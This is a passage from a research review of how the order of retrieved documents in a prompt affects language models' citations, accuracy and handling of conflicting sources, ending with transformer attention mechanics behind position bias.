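It is also risky to compare these odds with the odds for content. The advantage of the top place probably shrinks when the pages differ in something that matters, and the fitted odds probably apply only to near-identical pages. GPT-5's odds for a page on the right topic over an off-topic one were 221. If the topic and position advantages simply added up on the log-odds scale, GPT-5 would cite an off-topic page at the top ahead of a relevant page below it about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Vishwakarma and colleagues name position, topic, price and a recent date as the four features with odds above 100 in all six models, but in their own table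 only topic and position meet that standard. Stating a price had odds between 6 and 37 in four of the models.

The models cited pages by web address, so the advantage of the top page can't come from a preference for the label [1].

### Positions as detectors

A higher citation rate at the top could mean that a model recognises relevant documents better there, or that it cites more of whatever stands there. *Gold Panning* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2025) separates these possibilities by treating each position as a detector of relevant documents. Position *j* has a true positive rate *T*ⱼ, the share of runs in which the model cites a relevant document standing there, and a false positive rate *F*ⱼ, the share in which it cites an irrelevant one. The difference *T*ⱼ − *F*ⱼ measures how informative a citation at that position is. A citation is strong evidence of relevance at a position with rates of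 0.9 and 0.1, but no evidence at one with rates of 0.6 and 0.6, even though the model often cites the document there.

The experiment measured the rates on two sets of reasoning puzzles, with one relevant document placed among 99 irrelevant ones. It tested 11 of the 100 positions, using 50 sets of documents for each, and interpolated the rates for the rest. For Gemma-3-12B, the two rates differed greatly near the beginning and end of the prompt and much less in the middle.

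This conflicts with the additive formula behind rotation, *r* = *w* + *b*. If a position added the same amount to every document's citation rate, it would raise *T* and *F* equally, and *T* − *F* would be the same at every position. So for this model, the advantage of a position depended on the document in it.

Their method uses the uneven detectors to find the relevant document, in these steps:

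1. Give every document a 50 percent chance of being relevant.
2. Put the documents in some order and ask the model which ones it would cite.
3. Update each document's chance with Bayes' rule, using the rates of the position where it stood.
4. Sort the documents by their new chances, put the likeliest in the most informative positions, and ask again.

With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a citation raises a document's chance from 50 to 90 percent, and the lack of one lowers it to 10 percent. In a middle position with rates of 0.4 and 0.2, a citation raises the chance only to 67 percent and the lack of one lowers it only to 43 percent, so a missing citation there is weak evidence against a document.

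Byerly and Khashabi found that giving the informative positions to the documents that already look likely to be right works better than giving them to those that are still uncertain. On one set of puzzles with Gemma-3-12B, the first rule had found the right document in about 88 percent of cases after four rounds, compared with 72 percent for the second. Once a document looks right, the second rule moves it to a poor position, where the model often fails to cite it. Tang and colleagues' method of random shuffling reached 82 percent after eight rounds. Overall, Byerly and Khashabi's method needed 30 to 65 percent fewer calls than random shuffling to do equally well.

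One of the four models, Gemma-3-27B, had almost the same rates at every position, and reshuffling gained nothing over random orders for that model. It serves as a useful control because it links the gain to position bias.

The method assumes that citations of different documents in one answer are independent and that the number of relevant documents is known. Both assumptions may fail in a search product, and the first can't be right for a model that usually cites one page. The measured rates also only partly carry over to new questions. The rankings of positions from the two sets of puzzles correlated at 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B, but at 0.60 and 0.49 for the two OLMo models.

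Gemma-3-12B and both OLMo models did well at both ends of the prompt. An earlier benchmark, *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), had found that models can differ in which end they handle better. It used generated collections of about 100 conversations or news articles, each totaling roughly 93,000 tokens, with specific facts each planted in several documents. A model had to summarize the facts on one subject and cite every document that contained them. The score, out of 100, rewards both covering the facts and citing the right documents. The table shows how the score changed with the position of the relevant documents.

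| Model | Relevant documents at the top | Relevant documents at the bottom | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

All three models scored higher with the relevant documents at the top or bottom than in random order. Some of that gain may come from sorting, which also put the relevant documents next to each other. Comparing top with bottom avoids this problem, since the relevant documents were grouped in both. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored 10.3 and 7.6 points higher with them at the bottom, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8.2 points higher with them at the top. These models date from 2024, and their successors may behave differently.

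### Two pages that contradict each other

When pages disagree, their order can affect which one a model believes. On Han and colleagues' health questions, putting the correct page first raised accuracy by between 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance, and 19.3 points for Phi-4. The gains of the other five models were clearly significant.

Because every answer was yes or no, these figures also show which way the answers changed. If an answer flips when the two pages swap places, the model must have agreed with the first page in both orders or with the second page in both orders. The flip rate is the sum of these two shares, and the gain in accuracy is the first share minus the second. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other two, up to rounding.

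| Model | Gain with correct page first (points) | Flip rate (%) | Agreed with the first page both times (%) | Agreed with the second page both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 7.2 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Phi-4 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.1 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

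Qwen3-8B almost never chose whichever page came second in both orders, so its order sensitivity is nearly all a preference for the first page. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the order changed far more often, but about a third of those changes favored the second page. Qwen3.5-9B looks almost unbiased when judged by its gain in accuracy, but its answer still depended on the order in one case in nine.

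Some of these flips were between two very confident answers. One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the correct answer was yes. Qwen3-8B gave "yes" almost all the probability when the correct page came first and "no" almost all of it when that page came second. It also gave "yes" almost all the probability without any page. However, the two pages conflict less than their labels suggest. According to the "correct" page, exercise raises HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol, and lowers triglycerides, while the other page denies that exercise lowers cholesterol directly.

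Even with the correct page first, the models scored on average almost the same as they had with no pages. At best, adding a contradictory pair left their average score about the same.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that the direction of the effect can depend on the model even when the prompts are built the same way. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, and a fan fiction story gives it as $9.5 billion. The prompt told the model being tested to judge the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. It also contained irrelevant web pages, and the order was random. The test used 12 pairings of a reliable source with an unreliable one, with 600 questions for each pairing.

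Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate in all 12 pairings when the reliable source came before the unreliable one, by 7 to 19 points, and the difference was significant in 11. GPT-4o was less accurate in that order in all 12, by 1 to 22 points, and the difference was significant in 8. Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini showed no detectable difference in most pairings. The o3-mini result may be partly due to its low error rate of 1 to 8 percent, which left little room for a difference. Gemma 3 27B had an error rate of 13 to 40 percent, so its result is more informative.

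For GPT-4o, the order mattered most when the unreliable source was Reddit, with differences of 15 to 22 points, and least when it was an unattributed conspiratorial text, with differences of 1 to 3 points. All the models trusted Reddit more than the other unreliable sources, so order may matter most when a model has the least reason to prefer one source. This would agree with the very large odds that Vishwakarma and colleagues found for matched pages.

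Order also doesn't explain most of the mistakes. Every model was sometimes wrong in both orders, even with the order that suited it.

### Statements next to the question

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found that the later of two sources had an advantage. They asked 27 models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by two short assertions, one attributed to the user and one to a document. For a question about where a revolving door serves as a security measure, the prompt might begin "The answer is bank, documents say" and continue "The answer is department store, I assume".

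For each model, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts whether the answer is right from whether the model knew the answer without help, whether the user's assertion was correct, and whether the document's assertion was correct. They converted the effect of each factor to an odds ratio and divided it by the sum of the three. The table gives the median shares across the 27 models for the user's assertion and the document's. It omits the share for the model's own knowledge, which was between 38 and 44 percent.

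| Questions | Order before the question | User's share (%) | Document's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Document, then user | 29.1 | 21.7 |
| Common sense | User, then document | 19.9 | 35.8 |
| Arithmetic | Document, then user | 28.1 | 19.9 |
| Arithmetic | User, then document | 16.6 | 38.0 |

In each row, the assertion nearer the question has the larger share. The document leads by more when it is nearer than the user does when the user is nearer, which fits the finding that most of the models rely more on documents than on users. Five of the nine prompts used for each fit contained at most one assertion and were the same for both orders, so the shift comes entirely from the four prompts with two assertions.

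### Why the directions differ

The direction of the preference depends partly on the model. In the same test, Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards earlier sources and GPT-4o towards later ones. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found a similar split, with ChatGPT favouring the evidence it saw first and PaLM 2 and Llama-2-7B leaning towards later evidence. The two Llama models leaned in opposite directions, so a model's family doesn't predict its preference.

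Differences between models can't fully explain which position is favoured, though. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appear both in the health study, where each favoured the first page, and in the study of assertions, where the typical model relied more on the later source. The question came before the two pages in the health study but after the sources in the study of assertions, so in both cases the favoured source was the one next to the question. The same holds for the matched product pages, because in a tool call the user's question comes before the search results.

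This rule is incomplete. In the 2023 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the question came last, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the gold document came first, farthest from the question. Repeating the question before the documents changed little. The rule also can't explain why two models favor opposite positions in the same prompt layout.

The texts also differed in length. The health pages were whole passages from the web, while the assertions were single sentences, which may be easier to override. In the study of assertions, one source was the user. A user's statement that follows a document's can read as a reply or a correction, and in that case giving it more weight would be reasonable. Two web pages from a search can't be read this way.

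An experiment could test the rule with four prompts per pair of pages, showing the pages in both orders and putting the question before them or after them. If a model sided with the first page when the question came before the pages and with the second when it came after, the cause would be closeness to the question. If it sided with the first page in both layouts, the cause would be primacy. None of the studies above ran this test on conflicting documents.

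Researchers who study something other than order can average out its effect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether a model combines a supporting and a refuting piece of evidence correctly. It presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, so that order effects don't count as reasoning errors. It measures order effects separately by comparing how far a piece of evidence moves the model's stated belief when the evidence is placed first versus fourth, seventh or tenth.

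### Groups of conflicting pages

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each had about nine web passages, split almost evenly between yes and no. The models favoured the evidence presented first over the evidence presented last, which extends the result for pairs of health pages to larger groups.

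Repetition also affected the models' answers. Naphade gave four models only passages that opposed their initial answer. Between 63 and 68 percent of answers flipped when the passages were distinct, and between 70 and 77 percent flipped when they were paraphrases of a single passage. This is a problem for experiments that rotate real search results. If three of five pages copy the same press release, rotation puts each page in every position, but the copied claim appears three times in every prompt and is near the top more often than a claim made by only one page.

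In the same study, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B, for 200 questions, to name the passage whose removal would alter its decision the most, and then removed each passage in turn to check. The model was right for 26 percent of the questions, compared with about 11 percent for guessing among nine passages. Its reports were better than chance but, like citations, only a weak guide to what it relied on.

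### Summaries without a right answer

A summary of several viewpoints has no single correct answer, unlike a health question or a budget, so an order effect can only show up as a tilt towards one viewpoint, not as a loss of accuracy. Researchers tested for this tilt using 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour, one against and one neutral. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. Averaging over the six orders kept position and precedence effects from favouring one viewpoint.

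On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, Gemini's overviews were closest to the first of their three source articles, and this was true for all three viewpoints. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ, so Gemini's bias was towards the first article and did not decline gradually down the list.

Similarity in meaning measures influence only indirectly. An overview can resemble the first article because it repeats that article's claims, or because it borrows the article's framing and vocabulary while reporting all three fairly. The test also covers only one model and one subject. Still, if the effect holds in general, someone could make a "neutral" overview most resemble a particular article by placing that article first.

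## Evidence from real search results and search transcripts

A search engine may return several pages that contain the answer, or none, and it often returns pages that look right but are wrong. An order effect measured with one gold document and hand-picked distractors may shrink or change with real search results.

### Reordering retrieved passages

*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured position effects in the same models under controlled and realistic conditions. The controlled test used 500 factual questions from each of three public datasets, and the realistic test used another 500 from each. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the reference.

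They also measured how misleading each distractor was by giving a model only the question and that distractor, and telling it to answer from the passage or refuse. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of a refusal. They called a distractor hard (strong, in the terms used here) if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2.

The controlled test placed one relevant passage among weak distractors. Accuracy varied by up to 5 points with the relevant passage's position. For Qwen it followed a U shape, higher when the passage was near the start or end than in the middle. One weak distractor was then replaced with a strong one. The table shows Qwen's accuracy, in percent, with five passages.

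| Strong distractor | Relevant 1st | Relevant 2nd | Relevant 3rd | Relevant 4th | Relevant 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points when all the distractors were weak. A single strong distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points wherever the relevant passage was. With ten passages, none of them relevant, a strong distractor had a larger average distracting effect near the beginning or end of the list (36 to 44 percent) than in the middle (28 to 34 percent).

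In one of their examples, the question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the reference answer was 2002. The second passage listed the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City. The fifth covered only the Summer Games and gave 1996 as the latest held in the country. Qwen answered 1996. When the researchers moved the fifth passage to third place and left the relevant one in second, Qwen answered 2002.

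For the realistic test, they gave the models the top five passages from a search over Wikipedia, in five orders:

- the search engine's own order;
- the reverse, which puts the best-ranked passage next to the question;
- a random shuffle;
- an order that puts the best-ranked passages where the controlled test had found that relevant passages help most;
- an order that puts them where it had found that strong distractors do least harm.

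| Model | Search order | Reversed | Shuffled | Best for relevant passages | Safest for distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of the other four orders differed significantly from the shuffle for any model, or for Qwen with three other search methods. The one exception was with ten passages, where Qwen scored 71.0 percent with the order meant to help relevant passages and 68.9 percent with the shuffle. That is one significant result in 56 comparisons, and a 5 percent threshold would produce about three by chance.

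### Why the effect nearly disappears

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the strong distractors. A position that draws a model's attention helps whatever passage is there, and search engines put both relevant and misleading passages near the top. When the search engine matched passages by meaning and a second model re-sorted the results, 66 percent of questions had at least one strong distractor among ten passages, compared with 51 percent for a simple keyword search. The first method also found more relevant passages.

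The explanation is plausible, and the controlled test supports the part about strong distractors gaining from the same positions. But other factors also shrink the effect. Most of the top results from the better engines contained the answer, and a model given the answer twice depends less on the position of either copy. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered about 72 percent of such questions correctly with no passages and about 74 percent with five, so their order could make little difference. Repeating the five orders with the strong distractors removed from the retrieved lists would show how much of the reduction they cause.

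The expected gain from better ordering was also small. In the controlled test with weak distractors, Qwen's accuracy averaged 80.3 percent over the five positions and reached 82.7 percent in the best one. A perfect ordering would therefore gain about 2.4 points over a shuffle, and only on questions with exactly one relevant passage. If order changes 20 percent of the answers, a difference between two orders on 1,500 questions must be about 2.3 points to be statistically significant, so the realistic test could have missed most of the gain that the controlled test predicts.

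Cuconasu and colleagues tested each order against the shuffle, but their results also let us compare the reversed order with the search order, the default in a simple system. Across both list lengths and all four search methods, the reversed order did better in 12 of 14 set-ups, by about one point on average. This is weaker evidence than 12 wins out of 14 would normally be, because the set-ups share the same questions. The pattern fits a slight advantage for the passage nearest the question.

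The average score can stay stable while many individual answers change, as the flip rates in earlier sections showed, and the significance test here suggests roughly how many did. Qwen got 37 more questions right with the shuffle than with the search order. If the researchers tested all 1,500 questions together, that lead is non-significant only if more than about 350 answers (24 percent) changed between right and wrong. The one significant lead was smaller, at 32 questions, so fewer answers must have changed in that case. This calculation would not hold if they tested the three sets of questions separately, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Still, order may have decided the answers to many individual questions even where the table reports "no significant difference."

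The questions had short factual answers, and the models were all open, with at most 70 billion parameters. Passage order could matter more for questions that need facts from several passages, or for answers with citations.

### How many questions it takes

Small studies of document order can easily disagree, because a small set of test questions can hide an order effect or exaggerate it. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) repeats earlier experiments with current models and identifies the choice of test questions as a major source of variation. The researchers drew many subsets of different sizes from a larger pool and looked for the size at which the trends stopped changing from one subset to the next. They then used fixed sets of that size to retest position effects, both with known relevant documents and with the results of a real search.

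The formula for chance differences between positions, √(*d*/*n*), also shows why small sets mislead. The table gives the standard deviation of the measured effect when putting the best document first raises a model's accuracy by 3 points and changes 20 percent of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right (*d* = 0.2).

| Questions | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of measuring an effect in the wrong direction (%) |
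|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 32 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 1,500 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Because the errors are symmetrical, the last column also gives the chance of measuring at least twice the real effect. With 50 questions, about a third of studies would find that the first position hurts, and another third would find that it helps by 6 points or more.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley used results from a long-running series of search evaluations to estimate how often a different set of questions of the same size would reverse a comparison between two search systems.

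*Lost in the Evidence?* re-examined a recent industry study and got different results. It attributes the difference to the study's limited range of questions and its use of language models as judges. In the tests with real search, the effects of document order and of the number of documents depended strongly on the search quality and the model. A result from an idealised set-up may therefore not carry over to a working system, even when the sample is large enough.

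### Swapping two pages in a recorded search

Selvam and Ghosh studied citations instead of accuracy, using documents from searches that a model had run itself. The Global Entry question was one of their cases. Their procedure had five steps.

1. GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions on ten topics, running its own searches. Each search returned five pages. In all there were 346 searches and 1,490 different pages, and the researchers saved every message.
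2. Before the searches, they fixed a list of facts that a good answer to each question must contain. Another model, Grok 4.3, then read the pages without titles, addresses or ranks and marked which facts each page supported. It had to quote the supporting words, and a program checked that the quotation was exact.
3. A program chose at most one pair of pages per question, both from the same search and both supporting the same fact. It saw neither the ranks nor the citations, so it could not favour pairs whose citations looked easy to move. This left 113 pairs. One of the researchers later checked them without seeing ranks or outcomes and confirmed 103.
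4. In each pair, a fixed rule made one page the target. Grok rewrote it in two formats, as continuous prose and with headings and lists.
5. GPT-5.4 wrote the final answer four times per pair, with the target above or below its rival and in either format. Everything else in the transcript stayed the same.

The effect of order is the target's citation rate when it is above its rival minus its rate when it is below, averaged over the two formats. It was 7.9 points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 14.9. This was significant on its own, but not after correction for the 16 planned secondary tests. On the 103 confirmed pairs, the effect was 9.6 points. The researchers then swapped 56 held-out pairs, this time with the pages in their original wording, and the effect was 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.4 to +5.4.

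The two results don't contradict each other much, because their intervals overlap. The rewriting may also have contributed to the difference, since it cut the average target page from about 1,200 words to about 580.

### Why the swap is smaller than the observed gap

In the original transcripts, the citation rate was 85.1 percent for the first place in a search, then 66.0, 54.0, 49.8 and 42.8 percent for the next four. Selvam and Ghosh describe this 42-point drop as about five times the effect of swapping.

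Distance explains part of the difference. The 42-point drop is for a move of four places, but the swaps moved a page by two places on average. The paper lists how many of the 113 pairs stood in each combination of places, so the observed rates can be averaged over the same moves. The observed gap between the higher and the lower place is then about 20 points, which is two and a half times the effect of the swap rather than five times.

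Differences in page quality account for another part of the gap. The observed rates cover every page the searches returned, and about a quarter of the pages that Grok read supported none of the required facts. Such pages tend to come lower in the results and are rarely cited wherever they appear. In the swaps, both pages supported the same fact, which removes most of that difference in quality. The remaining 12 points or so still don't measure the effect of quality, because position may have a different effect on pages that are already worth citing.

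A page's rank in a search can differ from its position in the prompt, because the model ran 2.7 searches per question on average and each search's results followed the previous ones. The top page of the third search, for example, comes after ten others. Swapping two pages within one search moves each by at most four places in a prompt that holds about 13 pages.

The effect by distance shows how little the data can settle.

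| Places moved | Pairs, main test | Effect (points) | Pairs, held-out test | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −3.3 | 21 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 31 | +13.4 | 15 | −6.7 |
| 3 | 24 | +13.0 | 11 | +9.1 |
| 4 | 10 | +30.0 | 9 | 0.0 |

In the main test, longer moves look more effective, as expected if position matters. The held-out pairs do not show this trend. The 30-point figure is based on ten pairs, and its interval runs from 0 to 60.

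### What a result of zero leaves open

The held-out test makes an average effect of more than about 5 points unlikely for swaps of this kind, but a smaller effect could remain and would not be negligible. Chen and Koudas measured a 17.6-point advantage of first place over last for ChatGPT's model. If that advantage declined evenly over their eight places, it would fall by about 2.5 points per place, or 5 points for a move of two places, which is within the interval of the main test and at the edge of the held-out one. The two studies could therefore be measuring the same modest effect, although one used GPT-5.4 nano and the other the full GPT-5.4, and the decline may not be even.

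The average can also be zero when individual pairs show opposite effects that cancel out. The swap tests mostly used one run per prompt, too few to show whether a given pair shifts the same way each time.

Whether a page is cited at least once is a coarse measure when answers contain this many citations, because the lower page of a pair seldom goes uncited. Each page's share of the citations may still shift. A target page with headings and lists received 48 percent of the pair's citation markers when placed higher and 38 percent when placed lower, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. However, this comparison includes only cases in which the model cited at least one page of the pair in both orders. That selects cases by their outcome, and Selvam and Ghosh treat the figure as descriptive.

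The swaps also did not test the effect of moving one search's results ahead of another's, or of reordering pairs that contradicted each other on the shared fact.

### Rerunning the same prompt

Selvam and Ghosh measured the noise floor of 15 percent by sending all 120 prompts for 30 groups of questions a second time. The target lost its citation in 12 of the reruns and gained one in 6. The number of markers for the target stayed the same in only 62 percent of the reruns. The model ran at a temperature of 0.2, which allows little randomness in word choice, so a product with a higher setting could be noisier.

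The study mainly tested whether headings and lists make a page more likely to be cited. The outcome changed with format in 28 of the 89 groups of related questions, 18 in favour of headings and 10 against. But with 15 percent of decisions changing by chance, about 28 groups would show some change even if format had no effect. The average effect of 4.5 points was not significant.

Another test shows how a result from single runs can change when the prompts are rerun. The researchers put every sentence of each target's prose version on its own line with a list marker, without changing a word. Over all 113 pairs, this raised the citation rate by 6.7 points, an apparently significant gain. On the 30 groups selected for rerunning, the change was −1.7 points in the original answers and −8.3 in fresh answers to the same prompts.

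Averages were steadier for the number of citations. Headings and lists gave the target page an extra 0.50 citation markers per answer. On the 30 groups, the gain was 0.54 in the first run and 0.55 in the second, although individual groups' results correlated only weakly between runs (0.26). The total number of markers in the answers did not rise and the rival page did not lose any, so the target's extra markers seem to have come at the expense of other sources in the prompt.

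The researchers estimated that 45 percent of the variance in the format effect between groups came from chance variation in single runs. Running each prompt five times would therefore narrow the confidence interval by about 20 percent, while using the same number of calls to test five times as many groups would narrow it by 55 percent.

Changing the model that wrote the answers affected citations more than rerunning the same model did. Given the same transcripts, Grok 4.3 agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to cite the target in 70 percent of cases, while GPT-5.4 agreed with its own rerun in 85 percent. Many of Grok's first answers broke the citation format and had to be redone, which may account for some of the disagreement.

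### Citation counts from working systems

Most of what outsiders know about citations in commercial products comes from counting them. Chen and Koudas produced one of the largest sets of such counts by collecting 90 days of answers and replaying the questions. Among the pages that one of ChatGPT's searches returned, a page's rank alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in which pages the model cited, by a common measure of fit. Adding all the other measured features, including how well the page matched the question and the searches, raised this only to 32 percent.

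This doesn't show that position in the list matters more than content, because rank also reflects a page's relevance, through signals outsiders can't see. Only their experiment with shuffled sources could isolate the effect of position, which it detected for ChatGPT's model but not for Gemini's. Logs could not have shown this difference, because Gemini's interface returns the sources it used without a ranked list.

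Citation counts also depend on both which pages the search retrieves and which of those the model cites. In the replay, ChatGPT cited only pages its search had returned, so a page with no citations may never have reached the prompt. The searches also vary. When the researchers sent the same question twice on one day, the two sets of searches had 2.7 percent of their content in common, and the two sets of cited pages had 15 percent in common. If a page disappears from an answer between morning and evening, it is most likely because the model was reading other pages.

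This instability offers a partial remedy, because when the searches differ, the same page can come back at different ranks for the same question. An analyst can then compare the page's citation rate when it ranked high with its rate when it ranked low. This holds the page fixed, as an experiment would, but other things still vary, since a page ranks higher when the new searches suit it better and when its competitors are weaker. The result would probably overstate the effect of position, though by less than a comparison between different pages.

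Citation counts reliably show which sites a product's users see, how much this changes from week to week, and that pages low in the results are seldom cited. They are enough for a publisher who wants to know how visible a page is, but they don't show whether the page would be cited more if the product listed the same results in another order.

People can also show a falling curve. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) paid 34 people to write answers of about 250 words on 301 topics, using 20 ranked passages per topic and citing the ones they used. For each topic, people wrote three answers (a list, an essay and a news item), and GPT-4o wrote three from the same instructions and passages. Both the people and GPT-4o were less likely to cite a passage the lower it was ranked. GPT-4o used more passages per answer (9.2, against 6.3 for the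 people), and their choices overlapped by only a third.

The people cited passages in an order slightly closer to the ranking than GPT-4o did. The correlation between a passage's rank and its place in the answer was 0.39 for the people and 0.29 for GPT-4o. It was highest, at 0.51, when people wrote lists, many of which went through the passages from the top and copied a little from each.

The people and the model in this study all saw the passages in the same order, so the slope of either curve could come from relevance, position or both. People had a reason to favour the top passages, because they had to scroll to see the rest. The model received the passages in sequence, so position could have affected it too. Gienapp and colleagues could have measured how much of each slope depends on position, and whether position affects the model or people more, by shuffling the passages for each writer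 and recording the ranks.

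## Evidence on causes: model structure, training data and repairs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's representation using a weighted average of the representations of other tokens. The model sets the weights by comparing a "query" computed from the token it is updating with a "key" computed from each of the others, then scaling the results to add up to 1. A retrieved document can affect the answer only if some of this weight falls on its tokens.

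Token order affects attention through the causal mask and the position encodings. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, because the model is trained to predict the next token, which would otherwise be among its inputs. Position encodings change each token's query and key according to its position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that all other parts of a transformer compute the same result for a token wherever it is, so any position sensitivity must come from the mask or the encodings. Which positions a model favours, and how strongly, also depends on its training data, because the model learns its queries and keys from that data.

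### Why attention favours early text, and distance works against it

Under the causal mask, early text reaches the end of the prompt by more routes than late text does. For example, if three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them, the third token takes a third of its representation from each of the three in the first layer. In the second layer it averages again, but by then half of the second token's representation comes from the first token. The table gives the share of the third token's representation that comes from each token's original content.

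| Layers | From token 1 (%) | From token 2 (%) | From token 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 17.6 | 3.7 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this happens whatever the tokens contain. In a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the share from the first token approaches 100 percent as layers are added. The share of any other token shrinks exponentially, and their bound on it is tighter for later tokens. So adding layers strengthens primacy as well as making models more capable.

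Real transformers don't collapse onto their first token in this way, partly because they have residual connections, which add the result of attention to each token's existing representation. If each token in the example keeps half of its own representation in every layer, the shares after three layers are 45, 25 and 30 percent, which is already a small U. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include these connections in their analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, and find that the mask, the residual connections and the position encodings have competing effects that often produce U-shaped profiles of influence. Whether a very deep network collapses onto the first token then depends on how much mixing its attention does over all the layers. These profiles describe how much of each token's content reaches the end of the prompt, not how often the model answers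 correctly from it.

Position encodings usually favour nearby text. The most common, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position in the prompt, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues show that RoPE makes attention within a single layer decline gently with distance. A simpler encoding reduces the attention weight by a factor of e⁻ᵐ for every token of distance, where *m* sets the strength of the decay.

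Combining this simpler encoding with the mask gives a formula for the influence of a token at distance *x*. Up to constant factors, it is the number of routes through the layers times the decay:

C(*t* + *x*, *x*) × e⁻ᵐˣ,

where C(*t* + *x*, *x*) counts the ways to choose *x* things out of *t* + *x*, and *t* + 1 is the number of layers. It peaks at a distance of about *t*/(eᵐ − 1). With *m* = 0.1, the peak is 95 tokens back for *t* = 10 and 285 tokens back for *t* = 30, so more layers move it towards the start of the prompt and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. But a curve with one peak can't be a U. If the peak falls inside the prompt, this formula favours text at a middle distance, and if it falls beyond the start, it favours early text throughout.

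Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest a different possible source of the U. They trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the matching item, which was equally likely to be in any position. To test for bias, they put the same item in two positions, with the right label at only one, and compared accuracy when that was the earlier position and when it was the later one. Deeper networks were more biased towards the earlier position with every position encoding they tried. Both distance-based encodings weakened this bias, but RoPE weakened it less than the simpler decay did.

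Wu and colleagues then changed the training data so that the matching item always came first or last, with equal probability. Two-layer networks with position encodings showed a U-shaped curve. The U did not appear when the training data favoured only the first, middle or last place, or no place. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour the first place but couldn't learn to favour the last. So the mask alone produces a preference for the start, and in these small networks the U also needed position encodings and data that favoured both ends. Wu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether ordinary text favours both ends, though writers often put important information first or last.

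### What the backward-only rule costs when facts are out of order

The mask also matters when an answer requires several documents. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. One page names the director and another gives the birthplaces of several directors. If the page on birthplaces comes first, the model's representation of that page can't reflect which director matters, and the model can only connect the two facts later.

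Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested the effect of document order using 2,417 questions that each require two to four documents, with up to 20 documents in the prompt. They placed the necessary documents either in the order of the reasoning ("forward") or in reverse ("backward"). Neither order was consistently better for the eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which were used as released. When the models answered directly, the difference between forward and backward ranged from −1.7 to +2.5 points.

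A preference appeared after Huang and colleagues trained the models further on similar questions. The training documents were in no particular order, so the models could not have learned the preference from a pattern in that data. Huang and colleagues then trained the same models with a changed attention mask, which lets every token in the prompt attend to every other prompt token, while answer tokens still attend only backward. The table compares the two masks. Accuracy is for the documents in their original order, and the gap is accuracy with the forward order minus accuracy with the backward order.

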